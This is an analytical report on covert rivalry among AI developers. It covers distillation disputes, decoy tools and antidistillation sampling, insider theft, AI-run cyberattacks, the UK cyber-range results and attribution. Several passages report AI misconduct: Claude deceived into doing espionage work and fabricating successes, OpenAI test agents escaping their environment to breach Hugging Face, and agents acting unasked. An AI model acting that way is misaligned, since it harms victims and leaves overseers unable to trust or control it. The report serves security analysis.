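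The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, also claims that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. This claim is harder to accept because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's claims "groundless and legally unsound".

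Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days the Trump administration accused it of building the model illegally with Anthropic's technology. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers objected that there was no evidence for this and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. In September, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that more than 15,000 users had sent similar prompts, but that OpenAI linked only a core group to Moonshot. The campaign began on 1 July, and OpenAI saw a burst of up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, which was too late to have helped the original K3. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

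Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and have separately accused some of the same companies of large-scale covert copying, which makes it likely that the copying happened. But both companies benefit from these accusations, and Anthropic used its February findings to argue for restricting China's access to chips. No court has tested the claims. It is unknown how good the Chinese models would have been without the copying.

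American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. Moonshot had published that model's weights, so nobody needed a false account to use it.

### The decoy tools in Claude Code

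On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Anthropic blamed human error and said that no sensitive customer data had leaked.

The developer alex000kim read the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and found a feature for spoiling attempts to copy it. A coding agent works from a list of tools, such as one that opens a file, with a short definition of each. When the feature is on, Anthropic's server adds fake tools and their definitions to this list. A competitor that records Claude Code's traffic to train its own model will record the fake tools too, and its model may learn to call them.

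The code shows that Anthropic built this feature and could switch it on remotely for people using its own tool, but not how often Anthropic did so, whether a competitor ever recorded the decoys, or whether any copied model got worse. Alex000kim thought that a serious copier could find a way around the feature in about an hour. The leak made that easier because any competitor could then see what to look for.

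Anthropic's decoys are a form of data poisoning, but they differ from the sabotage of a rival's training run because Anthropic puts them only in its own product, and a rival gets them only by copying from it. The closest precedent is the Farewell operation, which planted faults meant to break Soviet factories and military equipment. A fake tool would probably just make a copied model work less well.

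A company could turn the same defence into sabotage by planting decoys that make copied models write insecure software. This would also harm the copier's customers, who may not know where the model came from. Even mild decoys could affect innocent people, such as a researcher who trains a small model on conversations that other users have published.

### Can a developer make its answers useless to a copier?

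Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to spoil copies by changing a model's choice of words. Often several words would do equally well at a given point in an answer. Using a stand-in for the copier's student, their method estimates how much each candidate word would harm a student trained on it, and makes the more harmful ones likelier. It gives each candidate the score

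score = log(p)/τ + λΔ

where p is the probability the teacher would normally give the word, Δ is the estimated harm to the student, λ sets how much that harm counts and τ controls how random the choice is. A higher score makes a word more likely.

Suppose τ is 1, λ is 0.2, and the teacher would normally choose one word 50 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent of the time. If Δ is −1 for the first word, 1 for the second and 0 for all others, their chances become about 41 and 54 per cent. But if the teacher would normally choose the first word 98 per cent of the time, it would still choose it about 97 per cent of the time. The method therefore mostly changes words that hardly matter to the customer.

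In tests on mathematics problems, student models that learned from the altered reasoning did much worse than those that learned from ordinary reasoning, even when the teacher was about equally accurate in both cases. A larger λ harms the copy more but also makes the teacher less accurate, so paying customers would get more wrong answers.

A model's owner can also mark its answers so that it can later prove the copying. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested a watermark that is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, too faint for a reader to notice. A student model that trains on the text picks up traces of the pattern. With access to the student's weights, the researchers could detect these traces even when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of chance alone producing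 such a result. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so a test like this could provide some of the evidence that the distillation dispute lacks.

Anthropic's main defence against copying is that Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes a stolen transcript less useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would still leave between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges from a campaign as large as Alibaba's. Anthropic also cannot count copying that it fails to detect.

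Anthropic's tighter controls may have moved the copying to OpenAI. Anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Nobody has published technical records that would verify this. If the account is true, American competitors have a reason to share what they know about copiers, because better defences at one company send copiers to the others.

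### Employees who took secrets

Insider theft of AI secrets is better documented than distillation because some cases have gone through the courts. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage charges required proof that he intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, but not that the government had recruited him.

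The best-known case between American companies concerns self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving project before leaving in January 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, sued Uber. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million but denied using Waymo's secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020. President Trump pardoned him the following January.

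A company that hires someone who took a rival's secrets is not automatically liable. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint but let xAI revise it. She found that xAI had made claims about its former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told them to steal anything or used what they took.

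### Attacks on rivals in other industries

Ticketmaster, the American ticket seller, spied on a smaller competitor called CrowdSurge. A former CrowdSurge employee who had joined Ticketmaster's parent company gave his new colleagues passwords to CrowdSurge's systems, which they used to follow its ticket sales. One executive wrote that the aim was to "choke off" CrowdSurge. Ticketmaster's parent paid $110 million in 2018 to settle a civil suit, and in 2020 Ticketmaster agreed to pay a $10 million criminal fine. A former Ticketmaster executive also pleaded guilty.

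A senior official at Cellcom hired a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, to sabotage a competitor, the Liberian telephone company Lonestar. In November 2016 Kaye used a network of hijacked devices to send Lonestar so much traffic that internet access failed across Liberia. Lonestar spent about $600,000 on repairs and lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue as customers left. The same network also cut off internet access for about a million Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany, which Kaye had not intended. A British court sentenced him to 32 months in prison in 2019. Investigators did not suggest that Cellcom as a company knew about the attack.

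A third case involves a foreign rival, the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel, which bought its control software from the American company AMSC. In 2011 Sinovel offered an AMSC engineer in Austria more than $1 million to bring the source code with him, and then stopped paying for AMSC's products. An American court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. In 2018 it imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million and recorded an agreement by Sinovel to pay $57.5 million in compensation, about a tenth of those losses.

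### What holds AI firms back

Deliberately damaging someone else's computers is a crime in the United States, with a maximum sentence of ten years for a first offence. The law on distillation is less clear. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that whether a model's answers count as trade secrets would be a novel question. A charge of unauthorised access might fit better, because the copiers used false accounts, but American prosecutors cannot easily try people who stay in China. An American firm that sabotaged an American rival's training run would therefore face a much greater legal risk than a Chinese firm faces by copying that rival's model.

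AI developers also buy chips from many of the same manufacturers and rent space from many of the same cloud companies, so an attack on a rival's data centre could stop the attacker's own work. Some developers supply their rivals. Anthropic, for example, has a deal to use computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Such a supplier would have an unusually good opportunity to tamper with a competitor's training, but it would be an obvious suspect and could lose a large customer.

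Staff who move between companies take secrets with them, including knowledge of any misconduct by their former employers. An engineer who helped to sabotage a rival might be working for that rival two years later. A state can keep a secret by hiring people for life and threatening them with prison if they talk, but courts would probably refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that a company used to hide a crime.

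Customers can punish a company too. According to Anthropic, the questions that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded to Claude included Chinese police work, surveillance footage from a user with likely military links, and login details for a Russian government database. If that is true, forwarding them exposed customers' secrets to an American company, which gives those customers a reason to leave and the Chinese government a reason to be angry with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

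Government protection weakens most of these restraints. Just Security argues that Chinese developers expect to gain a lot from distillation and lose almost nothing. It recommends that the United States cut off their access to American technology and, if they continue, to the financial system. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the allegations to hold back China's AI industry, so punishing a company could turn into a dispute between states. An American firm might receive similar protection if officials considered it essential to national security, particularly if it had attacked a Chinese firm.

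As the contest model implies, a large enough prize has a similar effect. Ticketmaster's $10 million fine would not deter a company that expected to build superintelligence first. Prison is a stronger deterrent, because the engineers and executives who carry out an attack would serve the sentence themselves, while most of the profit would go to shareholders. They therefore have a strong reason to refuse, unless they believe that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe.

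## What changes when AI systems attack and defend?

AI agents can now carry out most steps of a cyberattack with little human help, which makes attacks faster and cheaper and lets less skilled people launch them. In tests published in December 2026, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network with strong defences, typically for a few hundred dollars. Defenders can use the same models, and nobody has yet measured which side gains more. No public evidence shows that a state has used AI agents to sabotage a rival's AI project.

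### The stages of a cyber operation

Attackers usually start by choosing a target and studying it from outside to learn what systems it runs. They then look for a weakness and use it to get in. The first computer they reach is seldom the one they want, so they collect passwords and move through the network until they control the systems they need to copy data or do damage. They try not to set off alarms throughout.

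Much of this work is patient searching and testing. A human team needs roughly twice as many people to attack twice as many targets, while someone using AI agents mostly needs more computation.

| Stage | What it demands of a human team | What AI agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Judgement about what is worth attacking | Little so far, because people still choose |
| Studying the target | Many hours of routine searching | Agents can study many targets at once |
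| Getting in | Specialists who can find and use a flaw | Less skilled attackers can succeed, sometimes within hours |
| Moving through the network | Slow trial and error | Agents can test many routes quickly |
| Stealing or damaging | Knowing which files or machines matter | Agents sort stolen data quickly, but the evidence on sabotage comes mostly from simulations |
| Staying hidden | Time and restraint | Fast agents may be easier to notice |

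Automation does not speed up steps that require a person to be physically present. An AI agent would have needed someone to carry it into the Natanz plant on a removable drive, just as Stuxnet did.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

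People chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. The human operators approved the main steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could in theory supervise about 20 such operations at once.

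The real number was probably lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Anthropic's account warrants caution. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records. It did not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state or how it calculated the 80 to 90 per cent figure. It also promotes Claude as a tool for cyber defence, so it benefits if people believe that attackers already use AI this well.

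Anthropic could see the requests that the attackers sent to Claude, so its evidence about how much work the model did is stronger than its evidence about who was behind the campaign. However, the attackers mostly used freely available security tools, and ordinary scanning software also works much faster than a person. A skilled human team with the same tools might have broken into just as many of the 30 organisations. The campaign was espionage, and Anthropic does not report that the group damaged anything.

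### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has better evidence about what AI agents can do. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and records how far a model gets without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that Stuxnet targeted.

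In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version did better in May and also solved another range, Cooling Tower. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it reported results from the hardest, Zero Energy.

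| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first test | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
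| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to show how much the newer version of Mythos Preview improved on the first, but the jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is too large to be explained by chance.

AISI also gives models short tasks that each test one skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the full attack, so the short tasks may poorly predict how well a model can link many steps.

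A third measure is the time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 80 per cent of attempts. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies less than a threefold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the faster trend.

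Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than the earlier ranges do. An attacking model starts without any login details and must gain administrative control of the research division's computers. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not plant a route to that goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models found their own routes.

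GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

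The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features and the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated protection was running on the simulated network, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

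The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for an unwatched network, because better tools or a bigger budget might help the models, but a model might do much worse against an alert security team.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thinks the newest models might be able to compromise some British company networks by themselves, because many of these networks are less secure than the simulated one.

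A saboteur with this much access at an AI company would still have to know what to change. AISI tested whether the models could take control of the research computers, not whether they could spoil the research without anyone noticing.

### AI agents in real attacks

The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that criminals and other hackers were using ARTEX, a tool that coordinates AI agents to find weaknesses in networks. A developer had published it in July, supposedly for authorised security testing. Some attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The FBI said the tool needs little expertise and lets small groups run several campaigns at once. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial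 institutions.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its users must connect it to one. The FBI found that they mostly choose cheap DeepSeek models, which rarely refuse requests described as security testing. Attackers can therefore do real harm without the most advanced American models.

Some claims about what attackers achieved with AI are overstated or unverified. The FBI linked one campaign to more than 2,250 organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this is the number of organisations whose accounts the attackers tried to sign in to. Several reports said instead that the attackers had gained access to all of them. Amazon captured records from ARTEX agents on decoy computers, but could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere. The agents' claims may be false, since Claude often invented successes when working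 for GTG-1002.

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-linked group, used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, or about 13 a day. If CrowdStrike counted only confirmed break-ins, this campaign was far more productive than GTG-1002's a year earlier.

The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted hackers have also attacked the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, an AI-powered hack made some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. It is unclear from these reports how much of the work the AI did.

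Attackers can also damage hundreds of places at once without advanced AI. On 11 October 2026 hackers changed the temperature settings of refrigerators at about 700 French shops and food businesses. Food spoiled, and at least 15 fires broke out. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that experts thought the attack was easy because some of the equipment was obsolete or ran outdated software. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that Iran called the accusation "baseless". Old equipment may likewise help a state disrupt a data centre's cooling more than advanced AI would.

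### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder got into its internal systems, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says a system of autonomous AI agents carried out the whole attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts this with earlier attacks, in which people used AI for particular tasks such as writing deceptive emails.

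Hugging Face did not know at first who was running the agents or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. The agents had left the environment where OpenAI was testing them.

Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself, and its system for sorting security alerts with a language model flagged the intrusion. Investigators first sent the records to leading commercial models to find out what the intruder had done. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

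The investigators then used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so no stolen passwords or attack records left the company. With its help they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they would normally expect to take days. They found that the agents had entered a limited number of internal data sets, but found no evidence of tampering with public models and data.

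People did much of the defensive work in this incident. AI raised the alarm and read the records, while people closed the security holes, replaced the passwords and rebuilt the affected computers. Hugging Face has since changed its systems so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Speeding up the human response evidently mattered as much as having a good model.

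The investigators' use of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, would have been riskier if China had been behind the attack. Running the model on private computers stopped data from leaking, but it would not have protected against a backdoor that made the model overlook certain intruders. Nobody has alleged that GLM-5.2 has such a backdoor, though a cautious defender could still have a model from another country check the results.

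Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It does not think commercial providers should drop their safeguards. Providers could still give known security teams special access, but they would have to prevent attackers from posing as those teams.

### Does automation help attackers or defenders?

If defenders find and repair a software flaw before attackers can use it, the attackers have to look for another. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a two-year competition to automate this work. In the final, seven teams built AI systems to search software in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the teams together found 54 of the flaws (77 per cent) and repaired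 43, at about $152 per repair. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent.

Defenders gain a lot if they repair flaws before an attacker searches for them. An attacker with exactly the same tools as these teams would find 54 usable flaws before the repairs were installed, but afterwards only the 11 that the teams had detected and could not repair. An attacker with different tools might also find some of the 16 flaws that every team missed.

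Even a few remaining flaws can be a problem, because an attacker may need only one to get in. If defenders repair each flaw with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that they repair all n of them is

chance of repairing every flaw = rⁿ

| Share of flaws repaired | Chance that none of 10 remains | Chance that none of 100 remains |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (the competition result) | Under 1% | Practically zero |
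| 90% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

The table makes the defenders' position look worse than it is, because many flaws are hard to find or useless on their own, and getting in is only one stage of an operation. But it does show why a large company cannot rely on repairs alone and also has to notice intruders and limit where they can go.

Makers of security software also report large gains. Palo Alto Networks said that AI-assisted testing had found 75 security issues across more than 130 of its products, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*. The figure is the company's own, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the flaws in its products. Customers are protected from a flaw only after they install the fix.

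Installing repairs is often the slow part. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, but the operator of a power station or water system may have to wait until it can safely shut the equipment down. Some old equipment no longer receives repairs. The NCSC recommends taking such systems offline, which is hard to do if a service depends on them.

Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code and settings openly, while an outsider has to search in secret. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff had models look for mistakes in its own cloud systems. A provider can also detect misuse of its models and ban the accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

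That last advantage disappears when attackers run an open-weight model themselves. AISI's results suggest that these models lag the best commercial ones by four to six months at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Haigh expects open models as capable as Astra during 2027. However, AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would match the large jump that began with Mythos Preview.

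In a contest over AI, the balance between attack and defence probably differs from one target to another. A leading developer could use automation to defend itself well because it has recent equipment, skilled staff and early access to its own best model, whereas the small utility that cools its data centre has none of these. The FBI found that ARTEX is especially good at breaking into neglected systems such as supplier websites and old services. As developers improve their own security, attackers have more reason to go through their suppliers.

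None of this evidence settles the general question, because AISI tested attackers without human defenders and DARPA's test of defenders included no attackers. A useful test would put attackers and defenders in the same network and let the defenders respond. It would also measure how long the attackers stayed hidden, since AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

### Speed, intensity and control

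AI clearly improves speed and intensity, two of the three goals that Maschmeyer thinks attackers must trade off. A model that learns its way around an unfamiliar network in 15 hours shortens preparation that might take people weeks, and running many copies lets an attacker reach more targets. This supports Healey's objection that better tools might let a state improve on several goals at once.

The evidence on control is much less favourable to the attacker. ARTEX produces a lot of network traffic that may set off alarms, and its users rely on finishing before the defenders can respond. That may be good enough for a thief, but someone who wants to degrade a training run for weeks has to go unnoticed.

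An agent might also invent results, such as by falsely reporting that it has corrupted a rival's training data. The sponsor can't easily check, and might delay its own plans or attack again because of the false report. Agents may also do things that nobody asked for. OpenAI did not send its agents to attack Hugging Face, for example. A government whose agents got into the network of a hospital or an ally would have trouble convincing others that it had not meant them to.

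Human approval is the obvious remedy, and at present it takes the attacker little time. In the GTG-1002 examples, reviews took about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time. But if a faster model did four hours' work in four minutes, a ten-minute review would take about 70 per cent. The sponsor would then be tempted to skip the review, especially if it was trying to stop a rival's training run before the run finished.

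Sponsors can also lose control of the tools. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original in October after hackers abused it, but copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 installations visible on the internet. A state that built a much better attack agent would risk others capturing it and using it against that state's own companies.

Automation therefore seems best suited to espionage and to fast, visible attacks on many targets. It helps less with hidden sabotage, which requires precise changes and patience. That could change if models became reliable enough to follow orders exactly and report honestly.

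### Would national AI systems fight each other?

Fully autonomous conflict between national AI systems, in which each side's agents attack and defend without human orders, is conjecture. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the head of the NCSC has forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, but people could still be in charge of those attacks.

People who expect autonomous conflict base their argument mainly on speed. If an intruder can take over important systems in under three hours, a defender who has to wait for an official's approval may lose them. The defender therefore lets software block connections and shut down computers by itself. The attacker, whose targets now change by the minute, lets its agents change their plans without permission. Neither government wants to require human approval again unless the other does too, and neither can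 check whether the other has.

Hugging Face says defenders must use AI to keep up, which is the first step in this argument. The Zero Energy results add some support, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the Astra models succeeded in every completed run. If one generation of models makes that much difference, a government might fear that a rival only slightly ahead could defeat all its defences.

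A fixed test can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. A model that falls just short of solving a cyber range scores zero, and a slightly better one may solve it every time. That difference in scores does not show that the better model would beat the weaker one in a direct contest, especially if the weaker one were defending a network it knew well.

The need to automate defence is also a weaker reason to automate attack than it looks. A government can let software lock out an intruder in seconds without letting it break into another country's networks. Defence often cannot wait for a person to approve each action, but an attacker can usually choose when to begin and has time for a ten-minute review. A government that wants to avoid war has a strong reason to keep that review.

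The argument also omits physical constraints. AI agents need data centres, electricity and people to maintain both, and a defender can disconnect a network that it can no longer protect. Disconnecting would be disruptive, but a developer might accept a few weeks of isolation to finish an important training run. Agents outside the network would then need help from an insider.

An accidental clash between AI systems is easier to imagine than a planned war. OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to, and the company did not know for days whose agents they were. If they had entered a Chinese government laboratory instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate American attack and ordered their own agents to retaliate before OpenAI understood what had happened.

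## Can covert attacks be traced, and do they stay limited?

Governments have traced many covert attacks to the states behind them, though often months later. Past cyberattacks between rivals have rarely led to military retaliation, but most did little damage, so they may be a poor guide to what a government would do if it believed it had lost the race for advanced AI because of sabotage.

### Who acted, who gave the orders and who will say so

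Attribution involves three questions that have to be answered separately: which machines or people carried out the attack, who directed them, and whether a government will say so publicly.

To identify the hackers behind an attack, investigators compare network records and malicious code with those from earlier attacks. Hackers make this harder by working through other people's computers, and sometimes by planting false clues. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that resembled that of North Korean hackers. Kaspersky researchers found that somebody had forged the resemblance, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

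Investigators who capture an attacker's software may learn nothing about who owns it, as Hugging Face found after its breach. The provider of a commercial model may have a record of attackers' requests, but if they run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody outside their group has one.

Police can question a hired arsonist, but even a full confession may lead only to a middleman. Investigators usually need intelligence about payments or orders to identify the sponsor. In the murder-for-hire case that RUSI describes, American prosecutors had to link the defendants to Iran's intelligence ministry. Each step adds uncertainty. If investigators are 90 per cent sure which group attacked, and 80 per cent sure that a particular government gave that group its orders, they can be only 72 per cent sure that the government was responsible (0.9 × 0.8).

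Officials who know who carried out an attack may still not say so, because an accusation could expose their sources or create pressure to retaliate. Leaders may also disagree in public. Kreps, in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, gives the example of Russian hacking during the 2016 American election. President Obama and some prominent Republican senators called for aggressive measures against Russia, while President-elect Trump suggested that Russia's role was unclear and that retaliation was inappropriate.

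Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, eight months after the attack. In an AI race, a rival two months behind could take the lead long before such an accusation. Attribution might take even longer if the attack quietly degraded a training run, because the victim would first have to realise that someone had interfered.

In his chapter of the work by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. But a state might expect to stay hidden if it carried out a smaller attack, and threats of retaliation may not deter it. He thinks better attribution is clearly worth having because it helps deter attacks and, unlike a new weapon, gives a peaceful rival little to fear.

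### Why a denial can work even if nobody believes it

In 1964, British officials distinguished between "untraceable" and "deniable" operations. Cormac and Aldrich explain that in an untraceable operation, nobody could prove Britain's role and ideally nobody would suspect it. A deniable one might leave good evidence of Britain's role, but the government thought it could still get away with denying it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

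Britain could deny its covert war in Yemen in the 1960s, but the war was hardly secret. President Nasser of Egypt, whose forces were the target, knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card.

A denial that nobody believes can still help both sides avoid a wider conflict, as Carson's theory predicts. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Cormac and Aldrich argue that the lack of official acknowledgement helped prevent a crisis.

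Ambiguity can also divide the victim's allies. Russia gains time if NATO members have to argue about whether an attack has happened and who was behind it. Its unacknowledged operations also make it look more powerful than it is, because people start to suspect it whenever something goes wrong. A state with a reputation for sabotaging AI projects might likewise be credited with failures it didn't cause.

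A state can send a message through an attack it doesn't acknowledge, provided that the target notices the attack and understands what it means. Cormac and Aldrich argue that Israel's 2007 air strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor was partly a warning to Iran, and that the warning worked only because nobody would have believed an Israeli denial. British special forces' raids against Indonesia in the 1960s did not have the deterrent effect Britain wanted, because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor.

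Ambiguity also harms the sponsor, because rumours spread beyond its control and people may blame it for things it never did. During the insurgency in Iraq, many people believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment for shipment to Israel. In a tense AI race, a government with a history of covert attacks would find it hard to convince a rival that a fire at a data centre was an accident.

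### How the public reacts to cyberattacks

In survey experiments by Kreps and Schneider (2019), Americans read about attacks that had the same effects but used either software or physical weapons. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how secrecy affects support for retaliation, reports that support was lower after the cyberattacks. This suggests that respondents considered the means of attack as well as the damage. It is unclear why, because cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects.

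The Washington Post describes a survey of about 1,000 people. Many would not endorse even a cyberattack in response to a cyberattack that had done as much damage as an air strike. Some feared that the United States would suffer more in a long cyberwar because it depends more on the internet than its adversaries do.

Americans were also reluctant to retaliate after a real attack. In 2020 the US government discovered that hackers had got into its networks through an update to SolarWinds software, and it later blamed Russian intelligence. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 48 per cent of Americans had seen at least some news about the hack. Of these, 39 per cent supported a cyberattack in response, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. These figures imply that only about a third of all Americans supported one.

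SolarWinds was mainly espionage, so this is weak evidence about sabotage. People also become more willing to escalate when a cyberattack causes more damage and deaths, and when they believe a state was responsible. Support was greater among people who had followed the news, which suggests that a heavily publicised attack on an AI company might produce stronger demands for revenge, but these people may already have been more hawkish.

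Above all, the respondents were not leaders, so they had no secret intelligence and no responsibility for the result. Public opinion may restrain an elected government, but not if it retaliates secretly. These surveys of Americans also cannot show what Chinese leaders would do.

### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

Valeriano, Jensen and Maness compiled a data set of more than 250 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They recorded what each attacker was trying to do and rated how severe the attack was. In these data, victims seldom responded with something worse.

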